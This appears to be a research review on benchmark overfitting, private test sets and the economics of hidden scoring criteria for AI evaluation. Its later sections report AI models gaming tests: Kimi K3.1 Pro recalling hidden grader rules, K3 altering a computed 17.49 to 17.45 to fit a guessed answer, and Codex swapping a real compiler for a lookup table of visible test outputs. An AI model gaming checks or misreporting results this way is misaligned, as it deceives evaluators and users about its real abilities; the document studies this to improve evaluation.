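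Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They compared each submission's public leaderboard score with its private score, which entrants saw only at the end. Kaggle usually splits the test items at random between the two, so neither set should be harder, and a gap between the scores is better evidence of overfitting than it was for ImageNet.

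"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at the 34 competitions that ranked entrants by accuracy. In nearly all of them, the average gap between public and private scores was less than 2 points, and it was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but they had obvious problems. One had only 90 public items, and another had not split its items at random. Among the top 10% of submissions, overfitting rarely made a difference of more than about a point. There were more small gaps than chance would easily explain, especially near the top, so there was probably some overfitting, but not enough to matter much.

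The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public items. On yes/no items, the majority-vote attack with 35,247 random answer sheets would add about 12 points. The public and private scores in that competition were almost the same.

However, Kaggle entrants had little reason to game the public leaderboard, because the private items decided who won and overfitting the public ones only hurt their chances. An AI company that advertises its score on a public benchmark doesn't face a second test that decides whether it keeps the credit. The Kaggle study therefore shows that ordinary, repeated use does little damage, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate gaming. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which is far more than many language model benchmarks have.

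In their Kaggle study, Roelofs and colleagues did not analyse changes in rank, because entrants with nearly equal scores can easily swap places by luck.

Overfitting was more noticeable among language models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

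Some models still scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests memorisation, although the relationship was only moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36).

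An overfitted model could still be good at arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6% on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. The absence of a gap also doesn't rule out that a model trained on the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones.

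The uneven losses matter more for rankings than the larger but uniform losses on ImageNet. The order stays the same if every model drops by 12 points, but if one model drops by 8 and its closest rival doesn't drop, the old benchmark ranked the two in the wrong order or made them look equal when they weren't.

In October 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and quoted him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". His earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains the phrase. Statisticians had advised locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet, and the method worked anyway because the rankings held up. He doubts that this will continue with language models, because a worse model may rank higher if it had more training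 for the test. His remedy is to give all models equal practice, as he and Dominguez-Olmedo tried on MMLU and GSM8K.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* also accepts that a benchmark should in theory decay as people reuse it, and that benchmarks have still been useful in practice. The three studies suggest that training data explains the difference. Developers working on ImageNet trained their models on a known set of images and used the test only to check their progress, while a language model may have been trained on the test itself.

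### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public benchmarks with 4 private ones and did not find that the private ones stayed useful for longer, as might be expected if hiding a test prevents gaming. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, but secrecy made no reliable difference after the researchers accounted for other properties. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone.

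Four benchmarks are too few to settle the question. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, so four drawn at random would include no saturated ones about 6.5% of the time. Even if none of the four secret benchmarks had been saturated, the result would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues compared the saturation index itself, which contains more information than a count, but with four benchmarks only a very large difference would have stood out.

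A larger sample would still not show whether secrecy prevents overfitting, because a benchmark can be saturated without being overfitted, and vice versa. For example, if five developers trained on a leaked test to different extents, their scores might range from 75% to 95%, and the saturation index would be low despite the overfitting.

The study is a reasonable warning that private benchmarks also become less useful over time, but it offers little evidence about gaming. A better test would be to write new items for a group of public and private benchmarks and compare how much models' scores fall on the new items for each type.

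### How hidden items leak

Test questions are harder to keep hidden in AI benchmarks than in human exams. Truong and colleagues point out that people who take the SAT, an American college entrance test, can remember and pass on only a few questions, whereas the developer of a commercial model usually receives every question in full.

Zhang and colleagues sent the GSM1k problems to several companies, believing that developers don't usually train on such data, but kept back a small number of finished problems that no company had seen. If a later model does better on the problems they sent than on the ones they kept, the likely reason is a leak. However, only a large difference would show up with so few problems kept back.

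They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Setting an expiry date for secrecy is a sensible compromise because outsiders can eventually check the items for errors, and by then there is little reason to keep them hidden.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers online during the test, as Reiter notes in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*.

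The people who pay for a benchmark may also have access to it. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

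There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its agreement not to train on the items. But a developer that holds the questions and answers can still score as many versions of its model as it likes, with no evaluator to limit or even count the attempts. Errors can then grow like √(k/n), even if nobody trains on a single item. A set that the funder has never seen avoids this problem, provided the evaluator uses it for the scores it publishes.

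Truong and colleagues see a wider conflict of interest when a company both runs a private benchmark and sells services to the developers it ranks. The company could shape the test to suit its customers, and outsiders would have no way to tell. They recommend keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT's makers do roughly this, keeping its questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Publishing such material would help readers judge whether a benchmark is worth taking seriously, but it wouldn't show whether one developer had seen the questions early.

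### Comparing public and private scores

An evaluator with both a public and a private test set can look for overfitting by comparing a model's scores on the two. A model that scores much higher on the public items has probably been trained on them or adapted to them.

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, has several sets for this reason. Anyone can download the public puzzles. The organisers test commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which they acknowledge may leak because testing sends the puzzles to the developers' servers. They keep a fully private set for a Kaggle contest whose entries run without internet access. In December 2024 the organisers reported that o3, in its cheaper configuration, had solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles and 75.7% of 100 semi-private ones.

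That 7-point gap is weak evidence, though it looks suspicious. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the gap would be statistically significant only if it exceeded 9 points. One set may also have been slightly harder than the other.

Comparing several models helps show whether a lower score on the private set comes from harder items or from overfitting. If every model loses about 7 points, the private items are probably harder, which is how Recht and colleagues explained the drop on ImageNet. If most models lose 2 points and one loses 12, that model has probably overfitted. Splitting the items at random also helps. In one Kaggle competition with a non-random split, public and private scores differed widely for reasons unrelated to test-set reuse.

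*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests models on Thai law with questions drawn from court decisions. It ranks 33 models on 500 held-out questions, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. A public validation set is designed to match, covering the same areas in the same proportions, so a large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would be hard to blame on the choice of topics. If each set had 500 right-or-wrong items, a model scoring near 70% would need a gap of nearly 6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

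A small gap doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination. The answers in NitiBench+ come from existing court decisions, so a model that read those decisions during training could improve equally on both sets, even if its developer never saw a held-out question. The gap also can't reveal tuning, since practice in answering the way Thai bar examiners like would raise both scores.

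## When hiding the criteria should reduce gaming

Hidden test sets do little to stop tuning, but an evaluator can also hide the criteria, meaning which tasks count and how much weight each one has. Economists and computer scientists have studied this choice as a game in which the evaluator first decides what to reveal, and the developer then divides its effort between tasks to maximize its score. Hiding the criteria helps if it moves that division closer to what the evaluator wants.

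### Two tasks and a coin toss

Suppose a benchmark covers coding and translation. A developer has 100 days of work to divide between them, and each day raises its model's score on one task by one point. If the developer knows that coding counts for 70% of the overall score and translation for 30%, it spends every day on coding and scores 70 overall, whereas an even split would score 50.

Now suppose the evaluator tosses a coin after training ends to decide which task gets the 70%. A developer that worked only on coding scores either 70 or 30, while one that split its time evenly always scores 50. Both plans average 50, so a developer that cares only about its average score has no reason to prefer either. A risk-averse developer, which would give up some of its average score to avoid a bad result, chooses the even split.

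Announcing equal weights instead fails if the developer is slightly better at one task. Suppose each day of coding is worth 1.1 points. With equal weights, 100 days of coding score 55 and an even split scores 52.5, so the developer ignores translation. With the coin toss, coding alone scores 77 or 33, and an even split scores 53.5 or 51.5. The even split averages 2.5 points less, but a sufficiently risk-averse developer will accept that to avoid the risk of scoring 33.

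Diminishing returns also encourage a developer to spread its effort. Suppose the score on each task grows with the square root of the days spent on it. A developer who knows that coding counts for 70% and translation for 30% will spend 84 days on coding and 16 on translation. Under the coin toss, it will spend 50 days on each, even if it isn't risk-averse. But if the developer is equally good at both tasks, announcing equal weights has the same effect, so the coin toss gains nothing. Secrecy becomes useful when the developer knows something the evaluator doesn't.

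### A developer that knows more than the evaluator

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote him in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. They also mention Google, which became more secretive in response to manipulation while retailers were asking it to be more open.

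Their model has an employer and a worker with two tasks. One task takes λ times as much effort as the other, but only the worker knows which. The employer wants both done. If pay is a published weighted sum of the two results, the worker will do both tasks only if the harder one pays exactly λ times as much. An employer who doesn't know which task is harder could offer a choice of two contracts, each paying more for a different task. But each worker would choose the contract that pays more for the task they find easier, and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts of this kind can get both types of worker to do both tasks, however small the difference in effort.

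Their alternative is a coin toss between two pay formulas. In the simplest version, the employer pays for only one task and chooses it at random. Let β be the pay per unit of result and r the worker's risk aversion. As long as the worker does some of each task:

effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = ln(λ)/(rβ)

Suppose the harder task costs 10% more and β is 1. A worker with a risk aversion of 4 puts 53% of its effort into the easier task, and one with a risk aversion of 1 puts in 60%. A worker with a risk aversion of 0.2 does only the easier task, as it would under published equal weights.

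Random pay has a cost, because a risk-averse worker demands more money to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published contract is better for the employer unless three conditions hold:

- The worker knows something about its costs that the employer doesn't.
- The worker is risk-averse enough to do both tasks.
- The employer values balance enough to justify the extra cost of the harder task.

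Even then, the coin toss isn't always better. It works best when the worker finds the two tasks almost equally hard, when the worker is very risk-averse and luck barely affects the results, or when luck affects both results in the same way. In extreme versions of these cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew how hard the worker finds each task.

These findings cover only pay that rises in a straight line with each result. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published contract could give the same incentives for less money, but they exclude such contracts because workers would struggle to understand them. That reason is weaker for AI benchmarks, because model developers can handle a complicated formula, and a simple one may be enough. For example, an evaluator could announce that it will score each model on its weakest task, which rewards balance without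 hiding anything. This works only if the evaluator can name and measure every task it cares about.

### Random rules that everyone can read

Randomness can also reduce gaming when the rule is public. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules, such as those for approving loans, when people can change what the rule measures. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) models these changes as pure gaming that makes nobody more qualified.

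One of their examples has two equally large groups of applicants. Qualified applicants have a feature value of 2, and unqualified ones have a value of 1. Being accepted adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and changing a 1 into a 2 subtracts 0.5. If the evaluator accepts only applicants with a 2, every unqualified applicant changes their value to 2, and the evaluator accepts everyone. It is then right half the time, and accepting or rejecting everyone from the start would be no more accurate.

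Now suppose the evaluator always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 half the time. Changing from 1 to 2 raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is no more than the cost of changing, so nobody changes. The evaluator is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75% of the time. Braverman and Garg also prove more generally that when costs are reasonably simple and the aim is to maximize accuracy minus the cost of gaming to qualified people, there is always a best rule under which nobody has a reason to game.

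Braverman and Garg dismiss secrecy as impractical because information about a hidden rule will eventually get out. A random rule avoids this problem because applicants know the odds in advance. Geary and Gouk (2025) found in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, and is sometimes more accurate. It can't be less accurate because a fixed rule is a random rule with probabilities of 0 and 1.

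However, the evaluator has to keep its promise. Once nobody is gaming, it could get every decision right by rejecting all the 1s. Applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best fixed rule creates this temptation. They suggest using noisier measurements instead, because an evaluator that never receives precise information can't break a promise to ignore it.

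### Tasks the evaluator has never thought of

Tossing a coin to choose between two known tasks can't help with a third task that the evaluator has missed. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, addresses this problem. In its model, a task can be anything from one prompt to a whole dataset, and F is the set of all tasks that matter, each weighted by how often people need it. The evaluator knows some of these tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator first publishes its scoring rule and its method of choosing tasks. The developer then trains a model, after which the evaluator chooses the tasks and announces the score.

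Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list of tasks can guarantee the best model for society if it leaves something out. They start with any such list and the model that scores highest on it, then suppose that a missing task matters a great deal and that a different model is much better at it. The second model would be more useful, but the developer has no reason to build it. This is a worst case, and a fixed list may do little harm if the missing tasks need the same skills as the listed ones.

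Suppose the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection. A developer that wants the highest expected score will then weight each task by how likely it thinks the evaluator is to draw it. If it suspects there is a test for dangerous chemistry advice, it has a reason to work on that even if the evaluator never thought of such a test. This is true even if the developer isn't risk-averse, though without diminishing returns it might still put all its effort into the task with the best expected payoff.

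This broader effort depends entirely on what the developer believes. After Google secretly removed the reward for PageRank sculpting, site owners kept doing it because they believed it still worked. With benchmarks, a developer's outdated or exaggerated belief about what the evaluator might test helps the evaluator. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only a few kinds of task, random sampling gives the developer no reason to work on any others.

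Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much society can lose when the developer's belief is wrong. Let B be the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's belief and the true weights. To get this distance, take the absolute difference between the believed and true weight of each task, add these up, and halve the total. Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the developer expects the evaluator to choose from only eight of them. The distance is 0.2, so the loss is at most 0.8B. Since no loss can exceed B, this guarantee is weak even for a developer that knows most of what matters. A slightly more careful version of the same proof replaces the 4 with a 2.

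### How repeated tests reveal the criteria

A developer that sees which tasks come up will gradually learn what is in the evaluator's collection. This would happen even if the evaluator never announced a score, so it is a separate problem from a hidden test set becoming less reliable through repeated scoring.

Suppose the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and let |F| be the number of possible tasks. The developer starts with the correct weights and gives this belief as much importance as |F| observed tasks. After kt observations, a fraction kt/(kt + |F|) of its belief comes from what it has seen. In the worst case, what it has seen is completely unrepresentative, so the bound on society's loss is:

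4B × kt/(kt + |F|)

The table shows this bound for 400 possible tasks after 40 rounds. The last column gives the standard error of one round's score, assuming the evaluator draws tasks from a collection of 90 and a model's scores on those 90 have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Tasks revealed per round | Fraction kt/(kt + \|F\|) | Upper bound on the loss | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
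| 1 | 0.09 | 0.36B | 20 points |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.14B | 10 points |
| 8 | 0.44 | 1.78B | 7 points |
| 32 | 0.76 | 3.05B | 3 points |

These figures are upper bounds and don't predict the actual loss. Any bound above B guarantees nothing, so only the first row is informative. With the tighter constant of 2, the first three rows would be informative. At 32 tasks a round, neither constant gives a guarantee, but the actual loss could still be tiny.

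The fraction also depends on how much weight the developer gives its initial belief. The theorem as stated in Truong and colleagues' paper gives that belief the weight of one observation, but the proof gives it the weight of |F| observations. With a weight of one, the fraction would reach 0.98 after 40 rounds of a single task, so secrecy would stop helping almost at once.

The evaluator therefore has to choose between leaking tasks faster and getting noisier scores. Revealing one task a round keeps the collection private for longer, but the score then has a standard error of 20 points, which makes it nearly useless. Testing every model on the same task helps, since a hard task lowers every model's score, but a model can still score well just because it happens to be good at that task.

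### Correcting the task set

Hiding the collection only delays the problem. A better collection makes leaks less harmful, because if it matched what people need, a developer that learnt all of it would train for those needs.

In Truong and colleagues' model of correction, the evaluator discovers one neglected area each round and is more likely to notice larger gaps. It then moves a share ρ of the total weight to tasks in and around that area. They suggest that user complaints could guide this process, if people use models for a wide range of tasks and complain more about worse failures. Audits of the benchmark's coverage could also help.

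With ρ at 0.1, about half of the original bias is gone after seven rounds, and 1.5% is left after 40. The developer's old observations also go out of date, so the leaked fraction levels off at k/(k + ρ|F|) instead of rising towards 1. That level is 0.44 for 32 tasks a round and 0.02 for one task a round. Faster correction therefore lets the evaluator reveal more tasks and publish steadier scores.

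Alignment may not recover completely, because each correction is imprecise and can put too much weight on one area. In a numerical check by Truong and colleagues, this left a permanent error of about 0.4 in the bound. The actual misalignment was far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

They also give a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal per round, where σ is the standard deviation of the task scores:

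k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

For 400 tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and a σ of 0.2 (20 points on a scale from 0 to 1), the formula recommends about one task a round. The number is this low partly because the formula treats a unit of score variance as no worse than a unit of misalignment, while a leaderboard's users might consider variance worse. The formula was also a poor guide in Truong and colleagues' own simulations. At correction rates of 0.01 and 0.1, it recommended about 10 and 12 tasks, but the best numbers were 3 and 34. They say that at the higher rate a wide range of choices did almost equally well. These simulations used a σ of √2, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1.

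Correction is probably slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues simulated this game using 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They used statistical analysis to estimate what mix of eight underlying skills each question needed, and took a pool of 400 questions as the tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of these, and those used just four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide between skills, so getting better at one meant getting worse at another.

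In a single round, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best possible model for society. One that knew about only a few skills did much worse, even with many samples. With a published list, the developer never got beyond the evaluator's four skills. So random testing helped only because the developer knew about skills the evaluator had missed.

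Without correction, misalignment kept rising over 200 rounds, and it rose faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, it peaked and then fell. These results match the theory, but the effects were very small. In the main plot, misalignment stayed below about 0.006, on a scale where a good model was worth roughly 0.5 to society. A second plot, of total losses, implies an average loss of up to about 0.04 a round, which is still small but inconsistent with the main plot.

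At 32 tasks a round, 94% of the developer's final belief came from what it had seen, so it had learnt the evaluator's narrow collection of 90 tasks almost perfectly. Society still lost so little that specialising in them must have been nearly harmless, perhaps because the MMLU-Pro skills the evaluator knew were also the ones that mattered most. The loss could be much larger for an ability that has little in common with the tested ones, such as refusing dangerous requests.

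The MMLU-Pro data determined only the mix of skills. The simulated developer was a formula that always chose the best response, so the simulation tests the theory's logic but not how companies would react to secret criteria. The assumption of fixed capacity is also questionable, because a larger model trained on more data often improves at many skills together.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

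*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an evaluator that expects gaming, raises its pass mark to compensate, and keeps the pass mark secret. The paper calls the resulting increase in wrong decisions the "price of opacity".

A small misunderstanding can cause many of these errors. Suppose applicants with a score of 50 or more deserve a loan, but everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more reliable. A bank that sets its pass mark at 60 makes no mistakes if applicants know the mark, because everyone from 50 upwards can reach it and nobody else can. Now suppose applicants think the mark is 59. Those between 50 and 59 raise their scores to exactly 59, and those between 59 and 60 leave theirs unchanged, so the bank rejects every deserving applicant whose original score was below 60. If applicants think the mark is 61, only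 those between 50 and 51 wrongly miss out, because they believe they can't reach the mark.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loans from the lending site Prosper, using software to simulate how applicants would change their applications. When each applicant could learn from only a few earlier decisions, keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 earlier decisions, the increase was still about 4 points. When applicants could see only a few decisions, around half of the deserving applicants who would have passed under a public rule failed under the secret one. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her original application, but she changed it because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and the new version failed.

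The price of opacity can also be negative, since applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the lender's. The warning applies mainly to evaluators that set a high bar to counter well-informed gaming and then hide that bar. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator that can predict what people will guess can allow for it. An evaluator of AI models would find that hard. If it set a strict safety threshold because it expected developers to tune their models, and kept the criteria secret, it could fail a safe model whose developer had guessed slightly wrong.

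### Unequal access to hidden criteria

Secrecy also favours developers with better sources of information. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models two groups of people who try to work out a hidden rule from the results of others in their own group. Unlike applicants who game a loan application, these people can actually improve through their efforts.

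In one of their examples, three features affect a person's true quality, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn only about features 1 and 3, and the other only about features 2 and 3. The best hidden rule puts extra weight on feature 3, the least valuable, because both groups can respond to it. Their combined improvement is then about 1.15. If the evaluator published the true weights, each group would improve by 1, for a total of 2, so even the best hidden rule loses more than 40% of the possible improvement.

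According to Bechavod and colleagues, unequal information alone doesn't lower any group's true quality, but one group can improve much more than the other. A group's quality can fall only if the two groups also differ in which kinds of effort they find hard. If everyone knows the rule and it measures quality accurately, no group gets worse.

The effect of hiding criteria also depends on how people treat unreliable information. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models two groups that receive a noisy hint about the rule. When people took the hint at face value, the gap between the groups could grow without limit as the hint got noisier. The group that could change more easily was sometimes harmed more, presumably because it reacted more strongly to bad information. The gap stayed limited when people combined the hint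 with what they already believed. An AI company with a large budget could likewise waste more than a small one by chasing a rumour about a benchmark.

AI developers have unequal access to benchmark information, such as Chatbot Arena's data and the FrontierMath problems. A small laboratory has fewer ways to find out what a secret benchmark rewards. If some developers can guess the criteria and others can't, the ranking will partly measure how well each developer guessed.

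### Do AI developers fit the models?

The assumption that developers know more than evaluators is realistic. Developers know which improvements are easy to make to their own models and have private tests that outsiders never see. An evaluator of general-purpose models also usually wants balanced abilities, although a buyer looking only for a coding model might not.

It is harder to say whether developers are risk-averse. A company that fears an embarrassing result before a launch may be. But if most attention goes to the top-ranked model, a developer that is behind might prefer to gamble. In the coin-toss example, a developer that needs 70 points to take first place can't reach them by splitting its effort evenly, which scores 53.5 at best. If it puts all its effort into coding, it has a 50% chance of scoring 77. Random weights would then encourage the narrow effort they were meant to prevent.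 Evaluators could weaken this incentive by publishing broad grades instead of exact ranks.

Secrecy may also run out sooner than an evaluator expects, because developers can log the evaluator's prompts and work out which tasks they belong to. Logged tasks count the same as published ones in the leakage formula. An evaluator that tests several versions of a model in one month could lose as much secrecy as it had planned to lose in a year.

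Finally, the case for secrecy depends on whether developers raise their scores by improving their models. In their earlier paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues note that transparency can be better when people respond to a rule by improving. Telling developers that a benchmark rewards correct medical advice in many languages may lead them to improve that advice, whereas publishing a rule that rewards long answers, because graders tend to prefer them, mostly produces longer answers. So even an evaluator that hides its tasks and weights should usually tell developers which abilities it wants, so that they don't have to guess what to improve.

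## Undisclosed scoring rules in AI tests

AI benchmarks often hide their scoring rules from the model during a test, but far fewer hide them from the developer. The rules are often in a public repository. The economic theory of secret criteria assumes that the developer doesn't know them, so most evidence from AI tests is only indirectly relevant to it.

### Recall of hidden rules on Terminal-Bench

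Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task is a folder with an instruction, a software environment and a test script. The agent follows the instruction, and the script checks the result. The agent isn't supposed to see the script, but outside researchers have read these scripts, so developers can too.

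In November 2026 Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, of R40 Research, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had stated rules from the scripts as if they were part of its instructions. It did this in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study by Qin and colleagues, summarises their results.

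Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each model tried 63 tasks once, and an AI judge looked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the model had read while working. The judge found such rules on nine tasks for K3.1 Pro and one for K3. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap that wide would appear only about 2% of the time.

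In a second version, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro's list included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3's did on 6. This method finds more cases of a model recalling hidden rules, but it also pushes the model to produce rules, so some may be inventions that happen to match the real ones. K3's result gives a rough idea of how often that happens.

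One of the 66 tasks, music-harmony, requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instruction doesn't include the pitch range allowed for each voice. When K3.1 Pro listed its instructions, it gave a range for each of the four voices, and all four matched the test script. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges and a model could have filled them in from general knowledge.

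Another example is harder to explain that way. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation. Despite a concern about the physics, it decided against this on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such ban, and its submitted answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

K3.1 Pro probably learnt these rules in training. Its training data may have included the test scripts, or Moonshot or a company that supplied its data may have trained the model on versions of the tasks with the rules written into the instructions. The second possibility would explain why the model mistook the rules for instructions and kept applying one after the task had changed. Neither possibility requires an intention to cheat, as the accidental GPQA leak into Soofi S showed.

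The recall could affect which model comes first. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives K3.1 Pro 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If K3.1 Pro had passed all nine tasks only because it knew the hidden rules, its score on those 63 tasks would be 14 points too high, more than its lead over GPT-6 Astra. The actual inflation is probably much smaller, since the model may have failed some of the nine and would have passed others without that knowledge.

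The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark and got 67% for K3.1 Pro, the highest score it has recorded for any model. But an independent run uses the same tasks and scripts, so a model that has memorized the rules benefits just as much.

Evaluators can look for this sort of recall by reading transcripts of a model's actions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes it in a checklist for an AI reviewer. The reviewer treats it as a sign that the task was in the model's training data if the model adds functions that the task didn't require and that it had no realistic reason to add. The method works best when evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, which many companies don't release in full.

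### Models that guess at the grader

A model may also try to work out a hidden rule during the test. LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, noticed this in Kimi K3 and searched the reasoning of several models for phrases about graders, reference solutions and how the test was built. Its *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports such phrases in about 61% of K3's runs, 28% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 10–14% of the GPT-5.6 models' and none of Grok 4.5's.

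Removing mentions of evaluation from tasks did not reduce how often K3 referred to being evaluated. In LatchBio's comparison, K3 did so in 26% of tasks that openly mentioned an evaluation and 29% of tasks with every mention removed. In one run on another benchmark, K3 calculated 17.49 but reported 17.45, which fitted better with its guess at the answer the test's designer had in mind.

Runs in which a model speculated about the grader tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. LatchBio takes this as a sign that its benchmarks resist the behaviour. That may be true, but hard tasks probably cause both more speculation and lower scores, so the comparison doesn't show that speculation hurts performance. The counts also come from a keyword search, which misses speculation that a model doesn't write down.

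K3 stated a hidden Terminal-Bench rule on only one of 63 tasks. The tests were different, but it seems a model can think about graders constantly and still rarely guess their actual rules. This makes it less likely that K3.1 Pro was simply a better guesser.

### Hidden checks that expose gaming

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used hidden tests in *SpecBench* to measure how far coding agents game the tests they can see. They wrote 30 programming projects, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. For each project, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The researchers then score the finished program on tests the agent never sees.

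The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification covers everything in the held-out tests and tells the agent that people will use the features together. If s is the share of tests passed, the measure of gaming is:

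gap = s(visible) − s(held-out)

Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Scores on the held-out tests were often far lower, and the gap for Anthropic's Claude Code was 43 to 48 points, depending on the method used to search for better programs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap.

Three programs show what a gap can consist of:

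| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, written properly | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| C "compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

In one run, OpenAI's Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. The search software kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. An evaluator with only those tests would also have chosen the fake.

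Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare, and the database is more typical. Its agent wrote separate code for each feature, and these pieces couldn't pass information to each other. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as "reward hacking", their term for gaming, but part of it surely comes from difficulty, since it is harder to combine features than to make each one work. Even the genuine compiler lost 10 points. A third set of tests, new but no harder than the visible ones, would help separate gaming from difficulty.

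The same problem affects the finding that gaming grows with the size of a project. The abstract says the gap rises by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The body of the paper gives a rise of about 27 points at the 90th percentile, which describes the worst runs rather than the average. Project size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed the agents more of what the held-out tests would check, first by adding visible tests that combined features, then by adding visible tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent now had a reason to make the features work together. But the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap hardly changed on several other projects. Hiding the harder tests therefore had no consistent benefit, and showing them produced a better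 database.

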